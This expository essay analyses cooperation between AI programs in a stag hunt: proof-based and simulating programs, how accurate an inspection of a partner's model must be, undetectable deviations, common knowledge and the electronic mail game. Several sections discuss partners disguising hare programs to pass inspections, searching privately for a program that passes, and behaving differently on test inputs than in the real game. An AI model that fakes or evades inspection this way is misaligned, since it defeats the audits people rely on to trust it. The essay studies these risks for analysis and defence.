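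CUPOD doesn't protect itself here, even though DUPOC plays hare, because DUPOC does so as the result of a failed search, and a failed search is hard to prove. A successful search leaves a proof that anyone can check, but proving that a search failed means ruling out every text up to the limit. Duclaux and colleagues use a contrary program to show that such a proof can't always fit within the same limit. In stag hunt terms, the program looks for a proof that it will play hare against its own copy, plays stag if it finds one, and otherwise plays hare. It can't find one, because it would then play stag and the proof would be false, so its search fails and it plays hare. If a proof of that failure fitted within the limit, it would also prove that the program plays hare, and the search would have found it.

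The same difficulty can keep DUPOC from playing stag with a partner that plays stag. One of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study plays stag with every program except CUPOD, but it first looks for a proof that its partner is CUPOD. Against DUPOC, that search fails, so the program plays stag. To respond with stag, DUPOC would have to prove within its own limit that the search fails, and whether it can is an open question about the lengths of proofs. An owner who wants stag from DUPOC should therefore submit a program that is easy to prove things about, preferably a single line.

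Even specialists have misjudged these programs. DIMCID plays hare if it can prove the statement "if DIMCID plays stag, the partner plays hare", and otherwise plays stag. Critch and colleagues posed DIMCID against always-stag as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, DIMCID plays hare against every program, including always-stag. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID play hare. The "if" part would then be false, which would make the whole statement true whatever the partner does. Since a proof would make the statement true, a proof exists by Löb's theorem.

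These outcomes all carry over from the prisoner's dilemma because they depend on which action requires a proof, not on the payoffs. In a stag hunt, that action should be stag. The payoffs determine only whether the owners are happy with the result and whether they would want to submit a different program. In the running example, two DUPOC programs each earn the highest payoff in the game, so neither owner would want to switch.

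The results also hold when the programs cooperate only with high probability. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its partner will cooperate with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, itself cooperates with probability $q$. Two copies with $q = 0.9$ and independent draws both play stag 81 per cent of the time. In the running example, each gets $0.81 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 4.35$ on average, well above the 3 it would get from always playing hare.

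### Three or more players

Suppose three hunters get 5 each if all of them play stag. A stag player gets 0 if anyone plays hare, and a hare player still gets 3. The natural extension of the simulating program plays stag outright with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise runs both partners' programs and plays stag only if both of them play stag.

Three copies of this program will probably never finish. Cooper and colleagues explain that each run starts $2 - 2\epsilon$ new ones on average, which is 1.9 when $\epsilon = 0.05$. At that rate there are about 600 runs ten levels down. Some runs die out, but the rest multiply faster, so the chance that they all eventually end is only $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, or about 5 per cent. They are certain to end only if $\epsilon$ is at least one half, and the program would then play stag blindly at least half the time.

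Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the list begins 0.61, 0.33, 0.02. A program plays stag without running its partners if the first number is below 0.05. Since 0.61 is not, the program removes it and runs its partners on the rest of the list. They remove 0.33 and run their own partners on the list that begins with 0.02. Those runs all play stag immediately, and their results pass back to the programs that started them. Every branch stops at the same number, so none keeps running after the others have stopped.

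The tree is then certain to end, but it can still be very large because the number of runs at least doubles with each level. Most of these runs are duplicates. Each level has only three different runs, one for each program, so a computer that stores and reuses results needs fewer than 60 runs on average when $\epsilon = 0.05$. If one of the three hunters submits always-hare, the other two play stag only when the first number on the list is below 0.05, and each loses 0.15, as before.

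The programs can manage without a shared list if each passes its own private numbers to all the runs it starts. The runs still end together, but the real partners draw different numbers than the simulated ones do, so the programs can enforce less. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all share. Without a shared list, one pirate can average more than 10.6 pieces by grabbing extra gold three-quarters of the time, because the others' reactions aren't coordinated. This doesn't matter in a stag hunt, since nobody can get more than the 5 they get when everyone chooses stag.

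In the stag hunt, a program can also save computation by simulating only one partner, chosen at random. When three copies of such a program play, their simulations form a single chain that ends in stag. If one hunter submits a program that always plays hare, each of the other two plays stag about 9.5 per cent of the time and loses about 0.29. Cooper and colleagues show that this method fails in games where a player has to work out who defected first in order to punish the right person. A stag hunter doesn't need to know that, because hare is the best reply whoever defected.

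### When one side commits first

None of this is necessary if one player submits always-stag to a partner who reads it, but that player gets 0 if the partner submitted always-hare.

Submitting the programs in turn also removes that risk. In the interview with Filan, the designer of the $\epsilon$-grounded program notes that plain copying works if one owner submits a program first and the other owner responds to it. In the running example, the first owner submits a program that runs its partner and copies the result, so the first owner can get 5 or 3 but never 0. The second owner reads that program, sees that always-stag will get 5 and always-hare only 3, and submits always-stag. If the second owner submits another copying program instead, the two programs again run each other in an endless loop.

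## How accurate an inspection must be, and who gains by faking one

The programs described so far play stag because they predict each other without error. Someone who inspects a trained model will sometimes predict its move incorrectly, and the harmful mistake is a *false pass*, a prediction that the partner will play stag when it will play hare. In the running example, a player who acts on a false pass hunts stag alone and gets 0 instead of 3.

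### The false pass rate a player can accept

Let $q$ be the probability, before any inspection, that the partner will play stag. The inspection passes a partner who will play stag with probability $s$, and one who will play hare with probability $f$, the false pass rate. By Bayes' rule, a partner who has passed will play stag with probability

$$\frac{qs}{qs+(1-q)f}.$$

Stag is worth playing after a pass if this is at least the belief threshold $p^*$. Rearranging gives

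$$\frac{f}{s} \leq \frac{1-p^*}{p^*}\times\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The first factor on the right is 2/3 in the running example and 1/7 in Aumann's game. The second is the odds of stag before the inspection, which are 3/7 if $q$ is 0.3. With $s = 0.95$, the false pass rate can then be at most $0.95 \times 2/3 \times 3/7$, about 27 per cent, in the running example and $0.95 \times 1/7 \times 3/7$, about 6 per cent, in Aumann's game.

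| Chance of stag before inspecting | Highest acceptable $f$, running example | Highest acceptable $f$, Aumann's game |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 27% | 6% |
| 50% | 63% | 14% |

A perfect reader has $f = 0$, which is low enough for any $q$ above zero, so the belief threshold didn't matter for it. Once some false passes occur, the threshold and the player's opinion of the partner before looking both matter again.

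By the same formula, acting on an inspection's result instead of always playing hare changes the average payoff by $2qs - 3(1-q)f$ in the running example and by $qs - 7(1-q)f$ in Aumann's game. When $q$ is 0.3, an inspection with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$ therefore raises the player's average payoff by 0.36 in the running example but lowers it by about 0.2 in Aumann's game. Current audits may be less accurate. The best tool in the AuditBench experiments missed 42 per cent of planted behaviours. If a plan to play hare were as hard to find, $q$ would have to be about 0.4 in the running example, and 0.76 in Aumann's game, for a pass to justify playing stag.

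A second inspection helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If $f = 0.2$ and $s = 0.95$, then $f/s$ is 0.21 after one pass. In Aumann's game with $q = 0.3$, the limit for this ratio is 0.061, so one pass isn't enough. Two independent passes are enough, because they lower the ratio to 0.044. But if both inspections depend on practice games that the model recognises as practice, the second pass adds nothing.

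### When every partner must cooperate

Van Damme and Carlsson define the stag hunt for any number of players. The safe choice gives a fixed payoff, while the payoff from the risky choice, stag, rises with the number of players who choose it. In the strictest version, stag gives 5 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a player in this version has ten partners who have all passed an inspection, and each is independently 95 per cent likely to play stag. All ten do so with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$, just under the threshold of 3/5, so the player should play hare. With a threshold of 7/8, as in Aumann's game, three such partners are too many. When $q$ is 0.3, the player needs a false pass rate of about 2 per cent to be 95 per cent sure of each partner, whereas a rate of 27 per cent is low enough with a single partner. With a hundred partners, the player would have to be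 about 99.5 per cent sure of each to play stag.

Independence has the opposite effect here, making the hunt less likely to succeed. If the ten partners all run the same model on the same input and make the same choice, the chance that all of them play stag stays at 95 per cent. The hunt is also much more likely to succeed if it needs only nine of the ten partners. In that case, the chance of success is 91 per cent even if they choose independently.

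In a group, wrongly failing a good partner also becomes a serious problem. Say eleven hunters all want stag, and each inspects the other ten and plays hare if any of them fails. If each inspection independently passes a willing hunter 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 110 inspections pass is $0.95^{110}$, or about 0.4 per cent. In most of the remaining cases, some hunters play stag while others play hare. Inspecting each hunter once and showing everyone the results works much better. All eleven then pass 57 per cent of the time, and when one fails, everybody knows to play hare.

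### Who gains from a false pass

A hare player has the same motive to fake an inspection as to make a false promise. Faking a pass gains it nothing in the running example but raises its payoff by 1 in Aumann's game. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* reports experiments in which agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred one choice by their partner.

A partner that is sure the player will play stag does better by playing stag too, since it gets 5 instead of 3 in the running example and 9 instead of 8 in Aumann's game. Its owner therefore has a reason to disguise a hare program only if they doubt that an honest stag program would persuade the player to play stag.

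Suppose an honest stag program leads the player to choose stag with probability $a$. In Aumann's game, its owner gets $9a$ on average, while the owner of a perfectly disguised hare program gets 8, so honesty is the better choice whenever $a$ is above 8/9. If the player always inspects and acts on the result, $a$ equals $s$, the probability that the inspection passes a true stag player. An inspection that passes 95 per cent of true stag players therefore removes the motive to fake, even if faking is easy. The motive can return if the owner suspects that the player might not inspect or might ignore a pass. If $a$ is 0.8, for example, an honest program gets 7.2 on average, and a disguised hare program gets more than that if the disguise works more than one time in five.

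All this assumes that the partner cares only about its own payoff, but a business rival might also profit from the player's loss. Suppose the partner cares about its own payoff minus $w$ times the player's. In the running example, stag against a stag player is then worth $5 - 5w$ to it, and hare is still worth 3, because the player gets 0. The partner prefers hare once $w$ is above 2/5. In Aumann's game the threshold is only 1/9, so a little rivalry turns that game into a prisoner's dilemma. Assuring such a partner that the player will play stag only makes it more eager to play hare. Even a small $w$ gives a partner that plays hare in the running example a motive to fake the inspection, since luring the player into stag is worth $3w$ to it.

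### Accidents and rivals

It makes a large difference whether the inspection has to catch accidents or rivals. A partner might play hare by accident because its owner set it to be too cautious, or because its code doesn't recognise the player's. Nobody designed such a program to pass the inspection, so the player can estimate $f$ by trying the inspection on programs that are known to play hare. If $f$ were 27 per cent or more, the inspection would catch ten out of ten such programs less than 5 per cent of the time. Ten catches in a row are fairly good evidence that the inspection is accurate enough for the running example at $q = 0.3$. For the 6 per cent limit in Aumann's game, the player needs about 50 in a row.

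These estimates don't apply to a rival, who can choose a program after studying the inspection. Suppose each disguised hare program has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the rival can run the same inspection in private. In 60 attempts, the rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that passes. The rival can then submit that program, so the player's measured 5 per cent understates the risk. Against a rival, the player needs to know whether any hare program can pass, and how hard it would be to find.

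### Deviations that an inspection cannot detect

In the worst case, every hare program could pass the inspection with the right disguise. Duclaux and colleagues analyse this case with their model of partial transparency, in which a program receives a belief about its partner's program instead of the program itself. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive, and every action, some other program takes that action on receiving that belief and gives the partner exactly the same belief as the original.

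They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game, at least when neither player randomises over programs. Suppose that in such an equilibrium one player's action is not its best reply to the other's. That player could switch to a lookalike program that plays the best reply. The partner would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would gain, which contradicts equilibrium. Both actions must therefore be best replies, so they form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, as shown earlier, every such Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium outcome of the program game.

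In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out cooperation. In a stag hunt, it leaves both-stag and both-hare, the two outcomes the players started with. Both playing stag is still an equilibrium, but inspecting gives a player no assurance that its partner will play stag, because any evidence a stag program can produce could also come from some hare program. If all hare players use such programs, $f$ equals $s$ and the accuracy formula reduces to $q \geq p^*$, so the player needs the same confidence as it would without inspecting.

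In the running example, hare players have no reason to fake an inspection unless they profit from the other player's loss. An inspection that a determined faker could always beat might therefore still be useful there, because it would catch partners who play hare out of caution and don't mind others knowing. In Aumann's game, hare players get an extra 1 when the other player hunts stag, which gives some of them a reason to hide.

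If a player sees only how its partner's program behaves on a set of test inputs, the partner can change the program's behaviour on every other input without being noticed. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish the real game's inputs from test inputs.

At the other extreme, full reading makes every deviation detectable, since no two programs look the same. A stag hunter only needs to recognise one program, always-stag, without error. An owner who wants to cooperate can submit that program, and no hare program can be mistaken for it, even if the stag hunter can't tell the other programs apart.

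The theorem has a forerunner in economics. As shown earlier, reading one player's program turns a stag hunt into a game in which that player moves first. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, states that if there is any chance of misreading the first move, the only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the game in which both players move at once. But when that chance is small, there is also an equilibrium in which the first player randomises but almost always makes the choice it would commit to. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* uses this second equilibrium to reply to Bagwell, and describes a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it.

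Noise in the inspection can't eliminate mutual stag in a stag hunt, because mutual stag is already an equilibrium when both players move at once. But noise does make mutual hare harder to leave. With perfect reading, an owner who switches from always-hare to always-stag knows that the partner will notice. If the reading is even slightly unreliable and the partner was certain of always-hare, the partner will take the unexpected pass for an error and play hare. Its certainty makes $q$ zero in the accuracy formula, so no false pass rate above zero is low enough for it to play stag. An owner can therefore lead the way to stag only if the partner had some doubt about hare or has an inspection that can't be wrong.

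### Experiments with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues used the library of eight programs described earlier to test inspections between full reading and none. They gave each program a *caution* level. A program lists the partners that its information leaves possible, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removes. They blurred the information so that a program was most likely to confuse its partner either with others that behaved similarly or with others that had similar code.

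At a caution level of 0.8, with programs blurred by behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs generally needed to know more:

| Caution level | Transparency at which full cooperation appears, blurred by behaviour | Blurred by code |
|---|---|---|
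| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection, except in three narrow ranges of transparency where they kept cycling. The single sharp threshold depends on the answer Duclaux and colleagues adopted to the open question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, the more cautious programs can also cooperate in separate ranges of low transparency.

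These experiments use the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the earlier simulations, so the numbers don't transfer to a stag hunt, where both-stag is an equilibrium even at zero transparency and information adds confidence in it. The caution level corresponds to the belief threshold in a stag hunt, so a sensible owner would set it to 0.6 in the running example and 0.875 in Aumann's game. Both the experiments and the accuracy formula indicate that Aumann's game requires better information.

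Partial information can also lead DUPOC to cooperate alone, which it never does when fully informed. A version of DUPOC that acts on a belief about its partner counts how many of the possible partners would cooperate with it, and its actual partner may be one that wouldn't.

### A single number for how different two programs are

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study a much cruder inspection, in which each program receives one number measuring how different the two programs are. A mediator might supply it, or the programs might be able to detect that they share a code base.

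In their main example, each player submits a threshold. Each player's program receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its player's threshold. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first program cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, and the second if its noise is at most 1/2.

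The game is a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both players to submit a threshold of 1, and both then always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by 0.1, it becomes 20 percentage points less likely to cooperate, because its threshold is lower and the gap between the two thresholds is wider. Cooperating less raises its expected payoff by 0.2. But the wider gap also makes its partner 10 percentage points less likely to cooperate, which lowers the player's expected payoff by $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$.

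The same signal works in the running example if the players' common threshold is at least 3/5. If both submit the same threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1, each plays stag with probability $\theta$ and gets $5\theta^2 + 3(1-\theta)$ on average. Always playing hare gets 3, which is more unless $\theta$ is at least 3/5. At 3/5 or above, no other threshold does better, so the lowest stable common threshold equals the belief threshold of the original game. Both players always playing hare is also an equilibrium, whatever the signal measures, as it is with full reading.

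Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number, if it measures the right thing, can support as many outcomes as full reading does, including some that favor one player. For a class of symmetric games that includes their prisoner's dilemma, they also show that if the measure has a few natural properties, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. The stag hunt falls outside this class because a player's gain from switching to stag depends on what the partner does. The result matters less there, since the stag hunt's best outcome already gives both players the same payoff.

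Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant in which each player can try to forge this simple signal by making the number read zero, and sometimes succeeds. Let $m$ be the chance of success against a partner whose threshold is 1. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects and attempts the forgery gets 4 if it works and 1 if it doesn't, or $1 + 3m$ on average. That is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation when $m$ is above 2/3. With stag hunt payoffs, the forger does worse than an honest player even if the forgery always works, getting 3 instead of 5 in the running example and 8 instead of 9 in Aumann's game.

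Programs that learn also have trouble finding the cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, with each network in turn learning the best reply to the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting. A network gains nothing from cooperating with similar partners until its partner does the same. When the researchers trained each network beforehand to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached an equilibrium with partial cooperation. The average score across all 28 was about −2.8, on a scale where mutual defection scores −5 and mutual cooperation −1.

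### Partners who randomise

Even a perfectly accurate inspection can fail to reveal what a partner will do, because the partner's program may choose at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) distinguish between learning the probabilities of a partner's moves and learning which move it will make. Knowing that a program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability gives an opponent no advantage, but an opponent who can predict each move wins every time.

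If the partner's model in the running example plays stag with probability 0.8, a player who learns this number plays stag and gets 4 on average. A player who can also predict which move the model will make plays stag only when the partner does, and gets 4.6 on average. In Aumann's game, 0.8 is below the 7/8 needed to make stag the better choice, so a player who knows only the probability plays hare, even though the partner would usually have cooperated.

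A partner may also randomise on purpose. In the main example of Kovařík and colleagues, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for an investment. If she trusts it and it cooperates, both gain $20,000. If it cheats, she loses $100,000 to Bob. She can pay $2,000 to learn how likely it is to cooperate. Bob has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates, because she would still trust one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, he lowers the probability to 100/120, or about 83 per cent, where trusting the robot gains her nothing on average. Inspecting then can't earn back the $2,000, so she has no reason to do it, and without inspection she doesn't trust him.

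The stag hunt does not have this problem. If a partner plays stag with probability $y$ and the player responds with stag, the partner gets $3 + 2y$ in the running example and $8 + y$ in Aumann's game. Both payoffs are highest when $y$ is 1, so a partner who expects to be inspected does best to submit a program that always plays stag. Any randomness left in the program is accidental, perhaps caused by how the software picks words, and the owner would want to remove it.

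In *coordination games*, both players get something if they choose the same option and nothing if they don't. Kovařík and colleagues prove that inspection of this kind creates new equilibria in these games when it reduces the inspector's payoff only slightly. Both players do better in the new equilibria than if each randomised over all the options, but the inspector always does worse than at its favourite matching outcome, and the partner never does better than at its own. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that inspection can prevent the worst equilibria. This conclusion is a little strong, since they also prove that every equilibrium of the original game survives. The first result doesn't cover the running example, because a hare player gets 3 even when the choices differ. But the example fits the general pattern, since no inspection can improve on 5 each.

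More accurate inspection can sometimes prevent cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Bob must keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice could predict every random draw, she could predict the password and take the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities, a randomly generated password stays secret and cooperation remains possible. A stag hunter might likewise do better to ask only for the probability that its partner will hunt stag, if the partner would refuse to reveal more.

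## Whether each player must know that it has been read

An inspection informs only the player who carries it out. The partner must submit its program beforehand, and its best choice depends on whether it expects anyone to read the program.

Suppose player A submits always-stag and player B may read it before choosing. B needs to know only what the script does, not whether A expected a reader or even meant to submit it. A's choice, however, depends on the probability $a$ that B will respond with stag. Always-stag gets $5a$ on average and always-hare gets 3, so always-stag does at least as well only if $a$ is at least 3/5.

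The probability of B reading A's script that A needs in order to play stag depends on what B does without reading it. If B always plays hare in that case, A needs a probability of 60 per cent. If B is equally likely to play stag or hare, 20 per cent is enough, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. In Aumann's game, if B plays stag only after reading a stag program, a program that always plays stag gets an average of $9a$, where $a$ is the probability that B reads it. A program that always plays hare gets 7, so $a$ must be at least 7/9.

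*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) finds the same requirement in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In its example, player B holds a 1, player C holds a 2, and the team must play the 1 first. Player A can use one hint for both cards by telling C about the 2, because B can infer from this odd choice that B holds the 1 if B knows A's strategy. But A can't safely give the hint unless A knows that B knows the strategy.

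In the stag hunt, too, B must know A's program and A must have good reason to think that B knows it. These two conditions are enough. B doesn't have to know that A expected a reader, because the program outputs stag whatever A believes.

### Receipts for an inspection

The chain is longer when no program fixes either player's action. Suppose companies A and B inspect each other's AI models in private, and each learns that the other's model is suitable. Each then decides whether to commit its model to a joint project (stag) or keep it on its own work (hare).

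Philosophers call this *mutual knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* points out that mutual knowledge implies nothing about what anyone thinks the others know. A may doubt that B has finished its inspection, put the chance that B will play stag below 3/5, and play hare. B could send a receipt saying it has finished and is satisfied, but B would then wonder whether the receipt had arrived.

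*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that any finite number of receipts may be too few to secure cooperation. In its game, only one of two players learns which of two coordination games they are playing, and their computers then exchange messages automatically. The same argument works with the running example's payoffs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the two models work together, and A privately tests whether they do. If they do, the usual payoffs apply; otherwise, stag yields 0 whatever the partner does, and hare still yields 3.

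When the test succeeds, A's computer sends B a notice. B's computer replies with a receipt, A's computer sends a receipt for the receipt, and so on. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each company then chooses, knowing only which messages it received.

1. If the test fails, A plays hare.
2. Suppose B has received nothing. Either the test failed, or it succeeded and the notice went missing. The odds are 0.5 to 0.05, so B puts the chance that A's test succeeded at about 9 per cent and plays hare.
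3. Suppose A's test succeeded but A has received no receipt. Either the notice went missing (probability 0.1), or it arrived and the receipt went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that B received nothing is therefore 0.1/0.19, about 53 per cent, and in that case B plays hare. That leaves at most a 47 per cent chance of stag, which is below 3/5, so A plays hare.
4. Suppose B has received the notice, but nothing after sending its receipt. By the same arithmetic, there is a 53 per cent chance that A never got the receipt, in which case A plays hare. So B plays hare too.

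The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. After a successful test, nine messages arrive on average before one goes missing. Both companies may then know that the project would work, know that the other knows, and so on for several levels, and still get 3 each instead of 5. Better equipment doesn't help, because even if only one message in a thousand went missing, a company's last message would still be slightly more likely to have been lost than to have arrived.

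The argument depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for hare were 2 instead of 3, the belief threshold would be 2/5. The 47 per cent chance in step 3 would then be high enough for A to play stag, and B could play stag as soon as the notice arrived.

It also depends on the receipts. Suppose A's computer sends one notice and B's computer never replies. If B plays stag whenever the notice arrives, A expects $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ from stag, and both play stag after 90 per cent of successful tests. With automatic receipts, A expects a reply, so if none comes it lowers its estimate of the chance that the notice arrived from 90 to 47 per cent.

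Each company still has a reason to want receipts. If B plays stag on receiving the notice, A can wait for B's receipt and play hare if it doesn't come. The receipt arrives 81 per cent of the time, so A averages $0.81 \times 5 + 0.19 \times 3 = 4.62$, slightly more than 4.5. B then risks playing stag alone, so it wants a receipt for its receipt. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009), in *Three is a crowd*, describe stag hunters who lock each other into requiring many confirmations of confirmations before they act.

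One remedy is to let each player see what the other has received. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, compare this to a general who sees someone enter the other general's camp but can't be sure it was his messenger. In their version, chance decides which player learns the facts first, and each then gets a private, slightly unreliable count of the messages that have reached the other. If the counts are accurate enough, the players can again coordinate on the better outcome. With the running example's payoffs and 10 per cent of messages lost, a count that is wrong one time in five is accurate enough. The best results come when one player relies mainly on its own messages and the other relies mainly on its count of its partner's messages. Always playing safe remains an equilibrium, however accurate the counts are.

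The mail game is a doubtful prediction of how people behave. A company that has received ten messages plays hare only because it expects its partner to have worked through every step from the beginning, and to expect the same of it. If it expects its partner to play stag after three messages, it should play stag too. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested several versions in the laboratory. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson had predicted that players would heed the messages if sending them was voluntary or costly. The experiments gave little support to that prediction and contradicted it in some cases. This is evidence against one proposed fix, but it doesn't establish that people follow Rubinstein's chain of reasoning.

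### Small private errors about the payoffs

A similar chain can start without any messages. In a *global game*, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player sees them with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, with two players and two actions, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero. The earlier argument about players who slightly misread the safe payoff is a case of this theorem.

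Morris and Shin (2000) explain in *Global Games* why small errors matter so much. Suppose each player plays stag only if its reading of the safe payoff is below some cutoff. A player whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks its partner's reading is equally likely to be above or below it, however small the errors are. So it should choose as if its partner were equally likely to play stag or hare. This is the test for risk dominance, and it gives the same cutoff of 2.5 as before.

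One of their calculations, converted to the running example, shows how much players can know and still play hare. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.03 and both players read a safe payoff of 3. Each is then at least 99 per cent sure that the true payoff is below 4, at least 99 per cent sure that the other is at least 99 per cent sure of this, and so on for ten levels. Both play hare in the global game, although they could sensibly play stag if it were common knowledge that the payoff was below 4.

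The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The range of possible payoffs includes some that make hare the better choice whatever the partner does, and others that do the same for stag.
- Both players misread the same payoffs, and their errors don't depend on what those payoffs are.
- The way chance draws the payoffs and errors is itself common knowledge. Morris and Shin admit that this is hard to defend literally, since the purpose was to avoid assuming that players have common knowledge of the payoffs.

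Much of this changes when the players know the payoffs but may misread each other's programs. A reads B's program while B reads A's, so their noisy observations are of different things, and what A sees in B's code may reveal little about what B has seen in A's. When the payoffs are known to be 5, 3 and 0, hare also cannot be the better choice regardless of what the partner does. Doubt therefore has to start from the possibility that the partner's program plays hare whatever it reads, as always-hare does. It can then spread to programs whose action depends on how they read their partner, but not to always-stag. A player who reads always-stag with some error needs only a low enough rate of false passes for stag to be the better choice.

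Errors in reading a program may also differ in kind from errors in reading a payoff. A small misreading of a payoff gives a slightly wrong number, but misreading one word of a program can make a player think it will choose hare when it will choose stag. A player who has the exact text of a short script may make no error at all.

The theorem becomes relevant again if both companies build on the same base model and each privately estimates how often that model fails at the joint task. The failure rate affects what stag is worth to both companies, so each has a noisy estimate of the same payoffs. Both could then play hare even if their private estimates are very accurate.

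### How much shared belief is enough

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that some tasks require it. In their example, two agents have to settle on one of two values, and the task is complete only when the chosen value is common knowledge. If one agent picks the value by a rule and doesn't announce the result, the agents succeed only if the rule is common knowledge.

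A stag hunter doesn't need common knowledge, because stag is worth playing if the partner is at least 3/5 likely to play it too. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) defined a suitable weaker condition, *common p-belief*. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least $p$ likely, everyone thinks it at least $p$ likely that everyone does, and so on without end. Under common 0.9-belief, for example, every level may fall short of certainty, but none may fall below 90 per cent.

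An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone thinks it at least $p$ likely that it has happened. Monderer and Samet proved that to establish common p-belief in a fact, it's enough to find one p-evident event such that, whenever it happens, everyone also thinks the fact at least $p$ likely. Nobody has to check infinitely many levels of belief. Morris and Shin use this to show that if the payoffs of a stag hunt are common p-belief and $p$ is at least the belief threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both players play stag.

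Suppose a trusted inspector establishes that the two companies' models work together and emails this result to both. Each company opens the email before the deadline with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and neither sends a receipt. When both have opened it, each knows that it has done so and is 90 per cent sure that the other has too. The event that both have opened the email is therefore 0.9-evident, and the result is then common 0.9-belief.

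If each company plays stag after opening the email, stag gives it an average payoff of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, compared with 3 for hare. Stag is also better in Aumann's game, where it averages 8.1 and hare averages 7.9. Both companies play stag 81 per cent of the time, and only one does so 18 per cent of the time.

Messages in the mail game go missing just as often, so unreliability alone can't explain why cooperation fails there. The problem is that for any event that could support stag, such as B having received at least one message or at least five, a company can have its last message go unanswered and put only a 47 per cent chance on the event. The players therefore have common p-belief only for $p$ up to 0.47, which is enough for a threshold of 2/5 but not for 3/5.

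Global games have the same kind of edge at the cutoff, where the probability is one half. However small the errors are, the players never have common p-belief, for any $p$ above one half, that the safe payoff is below a given figure. Morris and Shin also report a result by Atsushi Kajii and Morris that explains why one half is the dividing line. If two players each need a probability of at most one half, any sufficiently likely fact is usually common p-belief between them. So small doubts about what the other player knows can't rule out mutual stag in a stag hunt where stag is risk-dominant, though they can in the running example.

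### Public results, registries and commitments

Public information is valuable because each player also learns from it what its partner has seen. Suppose again that the safe payoff is uncertain. Each player has a private estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both hear a public estimate of 3. If the public estimate has a standard deviation of 1, Morris and Shin's formula gives only one equilibrium, in which a player plays stag only if its estimate from both sources combined is below about 1.3. The cutoff is lower than the 2.5 without a public estimate because a player whose private estimate is low suspects that its partner's is closer to 3. If the public estimate is as accurate as the private ones, the game again has an equilibrium in which both usually play stag, and also one in which both usually play hare.

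Advertising prices offer some indirect evidence that publicity matters to people. Morris and Shin describe Michael Chwe's study of the Super Bowl, an American football final whose advertisements are exceptionally expensive per viewer. Chwe found that the companies that pay a premium for large audiences sell products people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers and beer, rather than products like batteries.

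A public registry, where every owner posts its program, uses the same effect. Both players know where to look, and neither waits for a reply. But a player may not have read an entry that is available to it, and an owner who posts always-stag still needs the partner to play stag with probability at least 3/5. Adding a log of who has read what can bring back the mail game. If A plays stag only after seeing in the log that B has read its entry, B has to wonder whether A checked the log in time. The registry could avoid this by closing the log at a fixed hour and showing it to both owners together.

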